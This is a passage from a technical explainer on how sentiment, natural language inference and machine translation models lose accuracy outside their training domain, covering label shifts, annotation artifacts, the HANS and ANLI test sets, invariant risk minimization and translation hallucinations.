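When positive reviews become rarer, the best label for a given wording can change. Suppose satisfied customers are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to use a certain wording. If half of all customers are satisfied, the odds that a review with that wording came from a satisfied customer are 3 to 1, or 75%. If only a fifth are satisfied, the odds before reading the review are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 4, or 43%, so "negative" becomes the better label. A classifier trained on an even mix would still answer "positive" and be wrong about 57% of such reviews.

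Chen and colleagues built this calculation into their models by making the share of each label in a domain a separate input. With two labels, the model computes

log odds of positive = log(share positive / share negative) + evidence from the text.

A user who knows roughly what share of the texts will be positive can supply that figure without retraining the model. With the true shares, average accuracy on a held-out collection rose from 78.9% to 81.9% for RoBERTa and from 64.7% to 69.5% for logistic regression. Estimating the shares from 250 labelled examples worked almost as well. RoBERTa gained 3.0 points, compared with the 4.8 it lost from the change of domain, which suggests that a good part of the loss came from different label frequencies rather than from misreading the texts. The exact proportion can't be calculated from these two figures, because the method also changes what the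 model learns in training.

Results from older sentiment tools support the same conclusion. Many social scientists use sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words with positive or negative scores. They label a text by whether its total score exceeds a cut-off. Chen and colleagues tested several lexicons on the five collections, then used 250 labelled examples to choose a new cut-off for each collection without changing any word scores. The General Inquirer, a lexicon from 1962, improved from 63.5% to 67.5%, and the more recent SentiWordNet improved from 60.8% to 68.0%.

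A different problem is that collections often use different rules to turn star ratings into labels. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* counts a three-star Yelp review as positive, while *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* counts a three-star Amazon review as negative. In a separate set of Amazon reviews with three labels, Chen and colleagues treat two to four stars as neutral. IMDb's ratings run to 10. According to *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022), the IMDb collection labels ratings of 4 or less negative and 7 or more positive, and leaves out those in between.

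A change in the labeling rule can lower accuracy substantially, even if the classifier follows its training rule as often as before. For example, a classifier might be trained to label three-star reviews negative and match its training rule on 95% of reviews. Suppose it is then tested on 1,000 reviews, 150 of them with three stars, under a rule that counts three stars as positive. On average, it labels 807.5 of the other 850 reviews correctly, but only 7.5 of the three-star reviews, because it departs from its training rule on just 5% of them. Its accuracy is 81.5%, a loss of 13.5 points.

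When two collections use different rules to turn ratings into sentiment labels, the target drop combines errors from misreading the text with errors from the change in rule. A model trained on the new collection learns both its vocabulary and its rule, so it does better for both reasons. To measure the effect of the text alone, researchers have to apply one rule to both collections before training and leave out the ratings on which the rules disagree.

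### Differences between reviewers

Customers also differ in how they rate products. One might give five stars to anything that works, while another gives them only to the best thing they bought that year. *WILDS* includes a sentiment dataset, Amazon-WILDS, that treats each reviewer as a domain. A model is trained to predict ratings of one to five stars from some customers' reviews, then tested on reviews by customers who were not in the training data. One review begins "Overall a solid package", which could mean four stars or five depending on who wrote it.

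The benchmark scores models by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that a tenth of reviewers get less accurate predictions. An average can hide large differences between reviewers. A model that is 78% accurate for four fifths of reviewers and 48% accurate for the rest averages 72%, the same as a model that is 72% accurate for everyone. Their scores at the 10th percentile are 48% and 72%.

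Some of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile is due to chance. Suppose a model is truly 72% accurate for every reviewer, and each reviewer has 100 test reviews. The standard error of one reviewer's measured accuracy is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or 4.5 points, so about a tenth of reviewers would score below 66% by chance. The fair comparison for the 10th percentile is therefore 66%, not the average.

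A training method can also lower average accuracy without helping the worst-served reviewers. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested a method called Fish, designed to find patterns that hold across many domains, on an earlier version of the dataset with 1.4 million reviews by 7,676 customers. Fish had lower average accuracy than ordinary training and the same accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers.

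*WILDS* selected datasets in which a change of domain substantially lowered performance, so Amazon-WILDS is not a random sample of the changes a sentiment classifier meets. The paper also reports changes that did not lower performance, including different product categories and years in Amazon reviews, and different users and years in Yelp reviews. New reviewers therefore lowered performance on Amazon but not on Yelp.

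## How do natural language inference models fare on sentence pairs from other sources?

Unlike star-rated reviews, labelled sentence pairs for natural language inference rarely exist already, so researchers often pay people to write them. Models trained on these pairs perform well on new genres of text as long as the new pairs come from similar workers following similar instructions. They perform much worse on pairs produced in other ways.

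### How researchers built SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers the caption of a photo without the photo and asked for three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

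Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used nearly the same procedure in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres. The training set covers only five of them: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five, which appear only in the development and test sets, are face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission, academic non-fiction and short posts about linguistics. A model's "matched" score is its accuracy on the five training genres, and its "mismatched" score is its accuracy on the other five. When other workers relabelled a sample of the pairs, their individual labels agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for SNLI.

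### Losses between genres and between datasets

Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the best models, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched ones. Its worst genre was *Slate*, at 67.9%, although *Slate* was in the training set. It scored 74.7% on fundraising letters, almost as high as on its best training genre. The researchers expected the gap to grow as models fit the training genres more closely, but it did not with RoBERTa. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI together, and it scored 90.8% on matched pairs and 90.6% on mismatched ones.

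Accuracy fell far more when models trained on one dataset were tested on the other. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, tested six models in both directions, including ESIM and BERT. The RoBERTa scores below come from a separate experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. The drops are calculated from the published accuracies, using matched pairs for ESIM and BERT.

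| Model | Trained on | Tested on | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | MultiNLI | 88.0 | 59.2 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| ESIM | MultiNLI | SNLI | 76.8 | 66.4 | 10.4 | 21.6 |
| BERT | SNLI | MultiNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | SNLI | 84.0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | MultiNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
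| RoBERTa | MultiNLI | SNLI | 84.8 | 80.4 | 4.4 | 9.7 |

Models transfer much better from MultiNLI to SNLI than in the reverse direction when measured by the source drop, but all three transfer worse from MultiNLI to SNLI when measured by the target drop. SNLI is easier than MultiNLI, so the source drop hides part of the loss when a model moves to SNLI. BERT's score fell by only 3.6 points from MultiNLI to SNLI, but it made twice as many errors on SNLI as a BERT trained on SNLI.

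The largest losses came on SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs. Its sentences describe photos and videos, so its subject matter is close to SNLI's. But its creators produced the pairs by rewriting descriptions according to rules, and workers only labelled the results. BERT trained on SNLI scored 56.9% on SICK. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that always choosing SICK's most common label also scores 56.9%, and that the best published system had reached 84.6%.

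Some of this loss probably occurs because the datasets define their labels differently. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK seems to use a narrower, more strictly logical definition of contradiction. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. SNLI's workers were describing a single photo, so they could assume that both sentences referred to the same things.

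### Clues in the hypothesis

ESIM and RoBERTa lost 0.2 points of accuracy when the genre changed, while BERT lost more than 30 when the procedure changed and the genre stayed roughly the same. One reason is that the workers who write the hypotheses leave clues to the label in them.

The label depends on the premise, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a neural network.

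The clues come from shortcuts workers took to save time. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which resemble the example in the instructions. For neutral pairs, they added a detail, often a purpose, so neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

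These clues carry over to new genres. On MultiNLI, the classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 53.9% on matched pairs and 52.3% on mismatched ones. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Although the premises came from different sources, one group of workers wrote the hypotheses under similar instructions. A model that relies partly on the workers' habits will therefore lose little accuracy on a new genre, so a high mismatched score is weak evidence that the model can handle text from outside the dataset.

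SNLI and MultiNLI share only some of these clues. Negation points to contradiction in both, but SNLI clues such as "outdoors" and "cat" reflect its photo captions, while MultiNLI's strongest clues to entailment include "some" and "various". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that such differences may make transfer between the two harder. The clues can't fully explain the difficulty, since SNLI's captions are also shorter and more concrete than most of MultiNLI's premises.

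Poliak and colleagues repeated the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets, and on six their model did better than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which workers wrote the hypotheses. There was no gain on SICK. But automatically generated hypotheses can also reveal the label. On one dataset that researchers had generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system with access to both sentences.

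Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the label, though different ones from those in human-written hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on those from other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much models that read both sentences depend on the clues. They split the SNLI test set into pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they tested, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. A model that used only the same clues would have got every pair in the second group wrong, so DIIN must have used the premise. Its overall score of 86.5% still overstates how well it would do on pairs without such clues.

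Accuracy may fall little on a new genre for reasons other than clues left by workers. In *MSCINLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2024) built a dataset of the same name from research papers, without asking anyone to write hypotheses. They labelled pairs of neighbouring sentences according to the phrase that linked them. If the second sentence began with "Therefore", for instance, they gave the pair the label "reasoning", one of four. They then deleted the phrase, and experts checked the labels of the test pairs.

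Sadat and Caragea trained RoBERTa separately on papers from six fields, with equal amounts of data, and tested each model on all six. On machine learning papers from the NeurIPS conference, the model trained on that field had a macro-F1 of 76.0, compared with 74.6 for the model trained on computer networking papers. Across all 30 pairings of different training and test fields, the average loss was 1.5 points. Scores varied by as much as 2.5 points between training runs, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. On hardware papers, the networking model scored slightly higher than the hardware model. Applying one labelling rule to every field may be enough to keep such losses small. Errors within familiar fields were a bigger problem. RoBERTa reached only 77.2 when trained on all five MSciNLI fields, while the researchers estimated that human experts would score 89.3.

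### Word overlap

Shortcuts can also involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The researchers also tested two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as "the actor danced" is in "The doctor near the actor danced". In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

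Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The overlap rules give the right answer for only half of the pairs. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right on the pairs where the rules work, but where the rules fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT got 39% of one type of misleading pair right, but none of those that swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

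HANS is a challenge set, but most of the accuracy that models lost on it came from what they had learned from MultiNLI, rather than from the difficulty of the pairs. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, so they were capable of handling these sentences. The exception was a model that ignores word order, which can't distinguish some of the pairs. Online workers without special training got 76% right, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is somewhat harder for people too. But the workers were about equally accurate on both halves, which they would not have been if they had followed the overlap rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

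MultiNLI does little to train a model out of the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut.

### Why in-domain scores favour a shortcut

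Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 90% of pairs in the source domain but only 55% in the target domain, while a sounder cue is right 80% of the time in both. If one model relies on each, a developer who compares their in-domain scores will choose the one that uses the shortcut, gaining 10 points on the source domain but losing 25 on the target. If a share t of the deployed model's inputs comes from the target domain, the shortcut's accuracy is (90 − 35t)%, which falls below 80% once t is greater than 2/7, or about 29%.

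Giving one model both cues doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how often only one cue is right, assuming two equally common labels and cues that make their errors independently.

| | Only the shortcut is right | Only the sound cue is right |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% |
| Target | 0.55 × 0.20 = 11% | 0.45 × 0.80 = 36% |

On the source data, the model does best by following the shortcut whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as if it had never learned the sound cue. On the target data, following the shortcut gives the wrong answer in about three quarters of disagreements. More source training data would not help, because the shortcut is the better guide there.

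### Equal scores, different rules

Two models can also have the same in-domain score but follow different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
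| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

Any two runs also gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI pairs on average. Yet one run might recognise most of the sentences with subject and object swapped while another recognised none, a difference that would not have been visible from their MultiNLI results alone.

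The runs varied more on some constructions than on others. All 100 were almost always right when the overlap rule gave the correct answer, and all failed on misleading passive sentences, where the best run scored 4%. Training on MultiNLI seems to have determined how BERT treats some constructions, while its treatment of others varied by chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the runs that handled word order and those that ignored it lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low training error, and a model can't move from one basin to another without its error rising on the way. Further training on the same data may therefore not teach a run that ignores word order to handle it.

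An in-domain score therefore doesn't determine which rule a model has learned, and a comparison of two types of model on HANS means little if researchers trained each type only once.

Even on HANS, an overall average can hide the problem. The 100 runs averaged between 96% and 99% in the three categories where the overlap rules work, and 28%, 5% and 13% in the three where they fail. Consistent mistakes in those last three bring the overall average down to 57%, which could be taken for guessing slightly better than chance.

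### Pairs written to fool a model

HANS tests for shortcuts that its creators anticipated. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues instead asked workers to find a model's weaknesses. Each worker saw a short passage and a label, then wrote hypotheses until the model gave the wrong label or the attempts ran out. Other workers checked that the intended label was correct. The researchers ran three rounds, each with a stronger model, and the third added news, fiction, speech and instructions to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two.

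RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. ANLI's test sets contain only pairs that had fooled a model, so this score doesn't imply that RoBERTa fails on two thirds of ordinary pairs. Workers trying to fool the models produced confirmed errors in 18% of their attempts in the first round and in about 8% or 9% in the next two.

ANLI has its own training data, so we can estimate how much of the loss comes from transfer. RoBERTa reached 53.7% after ANLI and a set of fact-checking pairs were added to its training data. The target drop was therefore about 23 points, compared with a source drop of about 60. Most of the source drop reflects how hard the pairs are. On HANS, by contrast, most models did very well after training on similar pairs.

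### Training against shortcuts

Deleting the pairs that a shortcut can solve, the most obvious remedy, may create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailment pairs. They would prefer to balance such words across the labels.

Adding counterexamples to the training data can have the same side effect. McCoy and colleagues left some HANS templates out of the additional training data and tested BERT on them. BERT did well on unseen templates with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but it got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because all the passives in the additional data were non-entailment. On a separate test of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the HANS-like examples improved accuracy greatly for short sentences and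 modestly for long ones.

Researchers can also change the training objective. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) starts from the probability of the premise P given the hypothesis H and the label y. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H).

The first term rewards the model for predicting the label from both sentences, the second subtracts whatever the hypothesis alone reveals about the label, and the last doesn't depend on the model. In practice, another classifier learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and training adjusts that representation to make the classifier fail.

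*Product-of-experts* training also uses a hypothesis-only model, but to give less weight to the pairs that model can solve. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this step lowered SNLI accuracy by 0.20 points. The SNLI test set contains the same clues as the training set, so this result shows that the method didn't reduce in-domain accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the method improved transfer.

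These methods require researchers to know roughly what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires only training data from several sources, known as environments, in which the shortcut is not equally reliable. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

sum over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here R_e is the average error in environment e, Φ is the model's output score, and w is a number that makes every score more or less confident. If the slope is zero, the model's confidence is already right for that environment. For a shortcut that is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the best score is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the second, so no single value suits both. A cue that is equally reliable in both environments has the same best score in each. A larger λ makes training discourage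 the shortcut more strongly.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on classifying the helpfulness of book reviews, the topics of news articles and the genres of films. They created shortcuts in three ways, such as inserting words that usually matched the label, and reversed the link between shortcut and label in the test data. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of task and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On helpfulness with inserted words, it raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data in which the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

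These results come from artificial shortcuts that reversed completely, which is a more extreme change than most natural shifts. None of the tasks was natural language inference, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT whose parameters they left unchanged. IRM may work less well when training changes the whole model, since a large model can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut.

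The choice of λ matters more when the shortcut carries some meaning. In another experiment, the researchers added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the label and 57.4% when it conflicted with it. IRM with a strong penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

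Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which IRM had limited benefits when MultiNLI's own genres were the environments. It worked better when researchers deliberately built environments with different amounts of a known bias. The hypothesis-only scores may explain why, since clues learned from five genres worked almost as well on the other five. A method that rejects cues whose reliability changes between environments would therefore have little to reject among the genres.

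## How far does translation quality fall outside the training domain?

Translation systems learn from parallel text, which pairs sentences in one language with their translations in another. Large collections exist for only a few kinds of writing, such as laws and film subtitles, so a system often has to translate text that differs from its training data.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured this drop in quality using five collections of German text and its English translation: European Union laws, documents from the European Medicines Agency, software manuals and interface text, the Koran, and film subtitles. They trained a phrase-based system and a neural system on each collection, then tested every system on all five. Phrase-based translation, the older method, looks up short word sequences in a table learned from parallel text and arranges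 the English pieces into a sentence. Neural translation uses a single network that takes in the German sentence and generates the English translation word by word.

Neural and phrase-based systems did about equally well on their own domains, with average BLEU scores of 30.9 and 31.7. When they were tested on a domain other than the one they were trained on, the averages fell to 3.9 and 6.8, and the neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 pairings of training and test domains. After training on medical text, for example, the neural system scored 3.9 on laws and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. Both translated the same sentences, so the difficulty of the text can't explain why the neural systems lost more.

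The phrase-based and neural systems also made different mistakes. For the subtitle line "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously faulty. The neural system trained on software text produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". A reader who knew no German would have little reason to doubt the last translation.

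### Two ways to calculate the loss

Neural translation improved quickly after 2017, mainly because the Transformer replaced older network designs. Müller, Rios and Sennrich therefore repeated the experiment with a Transformer in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They trained it on the medical collection, about 1.1 million sentence pairs, and tested it on all five domains. As a control, they trained a second Transformer on all five collections together. The table's last two columns are calculated from their BLEU scores.

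| Test domain | Trained on medical text | Trained on all domains | Source drop | Loss against the all-domain system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 61.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| IT | 17.1 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 27.6 |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 | 58.1 | 15.1 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 | 60.4 | 14.8 |

The two measures rank the four unfamiliar domains in opposite orders. The Koran has the largest source drop and the smallest loss against the all-domain system, and the reverse is true for law. Because there is only one training domain, the source drop is 61.5 minus the score on the new text, so it ranks the domains by that score alone.

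The medical system lost fewer BLEU points on the Koran than on law, but it lost a larger share of the all-domain system's score, 93% compared with 59%. BLEU can't fall below zero, so the system could lose at most 15.9 points on the Koran, and it lost 14.8. The loss in points is the better guide to where new training data would raise BLEU most, but the remaining 1.1 BLEU is a better indication that the Koran translations were useless.

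BLEU scores aren't comparable between domains, because they also depend on the texts and their reference translations. Laws and medical leaflets contain many stock phrases, each with one standard translation, which a system can learn to match word for word. A verse of the Koran or a line of film dialogue has many good translations. Scores of 62.3 on law and 15.9 on the Koran therefore don't mean the law translations are four times as good. Müller and colleagues concluded from the all-domain scores that the unfamiliar test sets were not inherently harder than the medical one. Their figures support this for law, but the low scores on subtitles and the Koran could come from harder text, freer reference translations or both.

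The loss against the all-domain system only approximates the target drop, because that system also learned from four other collections, which may have raised or lowered its scores. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, trained a separate Transformer on each of the five domains, so the true target drop can be calculated from their scores. Their medical system scored 56.5 on medical text.

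| Test domain | Trained on medical text | Trained on the test domain | Trained on all domains | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 18.3 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 | 40.7 |
| IT | 11.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 31.6 |
| Subtitles | 4.3 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 23.0 |
| Koran | 1.9 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 54.6 | 14.0 |

The order of the domains is again exactly reversed. The all-domain system scores within 2 points of the target-trained system on three of the four domains, so it was a fair substitute there. On the Koran it scores 5 points higher, because Aharoni and Goldberg had only 17,982 Koran sentence pairs left after removing duplicates, and data from the other domains made up for the shortage.

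Aharoni and Goldberg split the data into new training and test sets because they found many test sentences in the training data of both earlier versions. In Müller and colleagues' version, the training data contained 30.5% of the medical test sentences, 48.3% of the law sentences and 97.5% of the Koran sentences. Müller and colleagues report that they removed this overlap before training the all-domain system. If it remained in the medical system's training data, the in-domain score of 61.5 partly reflects memorization, and every source drop calculated from it is somewhat too large.

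Unfamiliar vocabulary explains only part of the loss. The medical training data lacked 2.4% of the words in the medical test set, compared with 9.4% for law, 18.2% for subtitles, 18.6% for the Koran and 20.1% for IT. The IT texts had the most unknown words, yet the medical system scored 17.1 on them and only 3.4 on subtitles.

Many languages have parallel text from only one or two domains, so developers can't avoid the problem by adding training data from others. Müller and colleagues tested German to Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers, using 100,000 sentence pairs of mostly legal text and government press releases. The Transformer scored 52.5 BLEU on legal text and 18.9 on blog posts. No system trained on Romansh blogs was available for comparison, so only the source drop, the 33.6-point difference between those two scores, is known.

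### Fluent translations of something else

A neural translation system has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence x into a list of vectors, and the decoder uses them to write the translation. It chooses each word yₜ according to

P(yₜ | x, y₁, y₂, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of that word given the source sentence and the words written so far. The decoder is therefore a language model of English with the source sentence as an extra input. In training it can reduce its errors by learning what the German words mean, but also by learning which English words tend to follow each other in medical documents.

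Müller and colleagues' medical system translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment", followed by a reference to section 5.2. This is a translation hallucination, a fluent translation whose content is unrelated to the source sentence. The error probably developed as follows:

1. The German sentence was unlike anything in the medical documents, so the encoder produced vectors unlike those the decoder had learned to use.
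2. With little usable information about the source, the decoder began with a word that often opens a medical sentence.
3. After "Pharmacokinetic", the word "parameters" was likely whatever the German sentence meant.
4. Each further word made a medical continuation more likely, until the sentence was complete.

The decoder doesn't check whether the translation covers the whole source sentence. A phrase-based system has to cover every source word, even if it can only copy the German word into the English sentence.

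To estimate how common hallucinations were, the study's first author rated 100 randomly chosen sentence pairs from each domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. The rater scored adequacy, meaning how well the translation conveyed the source, and scored fluency without seeing the source. The study counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

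| Translations from | Medical text | Average of the four other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2% | 35% |
| Phrase-based system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The phrase-based system and the Transformer had almost the same average BLEU on the four unfamiliar domains, 11.8 and 11.7, even though they made different kinds of errors. The phrase-based system wrote broken but partly informative English, while the Transformer often wrote good English that was unrelated to the source text. On the Koran, 36% of the Transformer's translations were fully fluent, compared with 2% of the phrase-based system's.

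The human references also had a rate of 2%, so the Transformer's 2% on medical text may only reflect rating error or faulty sentence pairs. The definition also covers fluent sentences that mistranslate the source but are still partly related to it. With 400 sentences from unfamiliar domains, the 95% confidence interval around 35% is plus or minus 4.7 points, but this doesn't account for the use of a single annotator, since a stricter or more lenient one would have arrived at a different figure.

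Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the ratings with two annotators and newly trained systems. In 500 translations per system from the unfamiliar domains, they found hallucination rates of 33% and 35% for two versions of the ordinary Transformer, compared with 1% and 2% on medical text. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency), but their disagreement is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

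### Does the decoder really ignore the source?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a way to measure how much each predicted word depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far, as shares that add up to one. When they made an English-French system continue from the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell sharply, even if that beginning was a single word. This fits the idea that a wrong start makes the decoder underuse the source.

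However, the researchers supplied the wrong beginnings in that experiment. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, applied the same kind of measurement to hallucinations that a system had produced itself. They triggered these in an English-Chinese Transformer by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a random word. The source's share of the influence was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. The hallucinations differed in that this influence came from a few source words, which stayed the same throughout the sentence. In a normal translation, the important source words change as the translation proceeds.

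"Ignoring the source" is therefore only a loose description, because the decoder does use a small, fixed part of the source, though that part isn't enough to determine what the whole sentence should say. Xu and colleagues used this pattern to detect hallucinations in translations of unaltered text, with better results than detectors based on large pretrained models. This suggests the pattern isn't limited to misspelled input.

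### Exposure bias

In standard training, a translation system learns to predict the next word of a reference translation from the source sentence and the correct preceding words. In use there is no reference, so the system predicts each word from its own previous output, some of which is wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A system trained only to continue correct translations may rely too heavily on the preceding words and fail to recover from early mistakes.

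Wang and Sennrich looked for this effect in the probabilities that their medical system assigned to each word of two candidate translations. One was the correct translation of a sentence from an unfamiliar domain, and the other was a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The system assigned clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation for only the first few words, and about equal probabilities to both after that. For medical source sentences, the correct translation had a much bigger lead at the start, so the system was less likely to start producing a wrong sentence.

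This also explains why searching harder for the most probable translation can make the result worse. Translation systems usually keep several partial translations at once, a method called beam search, and output the one with the highest total probability. Suppose the correct translation begins with a word of probability 0.30 and an unrelated medical sentence with one of 0.10, but the later words have probabilities of 0.7 each in the correct translation and 0.9 in the medical sentence. After six words the probabilities are

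correct: 0.30 × 0.7⁵ = 0.050

medical: 0.10 × 0.9⁵ = 0.059.

A system that keeps only the best partial translation at each step drops the medical sentence at the first word, but one that keeps many can retain it long enough for it to become the highest-scoring option. In Wang and Sennrich's ratings, the hallucination rate rose from 27% when the system kept one partial translation at each step to 33% with four and 39% with 50.

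To test whether exposure bias contributes to hallucinations, Wang and Sennrich continued training with a method that avoids it, minimum risk training. The system generates its own candidate translations ỹ of each training sentence, four in this experiment, and training reduces the expected loss

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × (1 − BLEU(ỹ, y)),

where y is the reference, BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and the sum covers the four candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The system therefore learns from complete translations of its own, mistakes included, and shifts probability towards the better ones.

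With minimum risk training, average BLEU on the unfamiliar domains rose from 11.2 to 12.0 and the hallucination rate fell from 33% to 26%. On medical text, the training domain, BLEU hardly changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. A developer who compared the two systems by in-domain score would have seen no reason to use the new method. That score did not reflect improvements such as the one on "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), which the original system translated as "Do not pass it" and the system with minimum risk training translated as "We have found it".

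More than three quarters of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training. If that training removes exposure bias, as Wang and Sennrich argue, then exposure bias can't be the main cause of the hallucinations. The experiment may even overstate the role of exposure bias, because minimum risk training also switches the system from optimising single words to optimising the quality of whole sentences, which could explain part of the gain.

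### How much better training recovers

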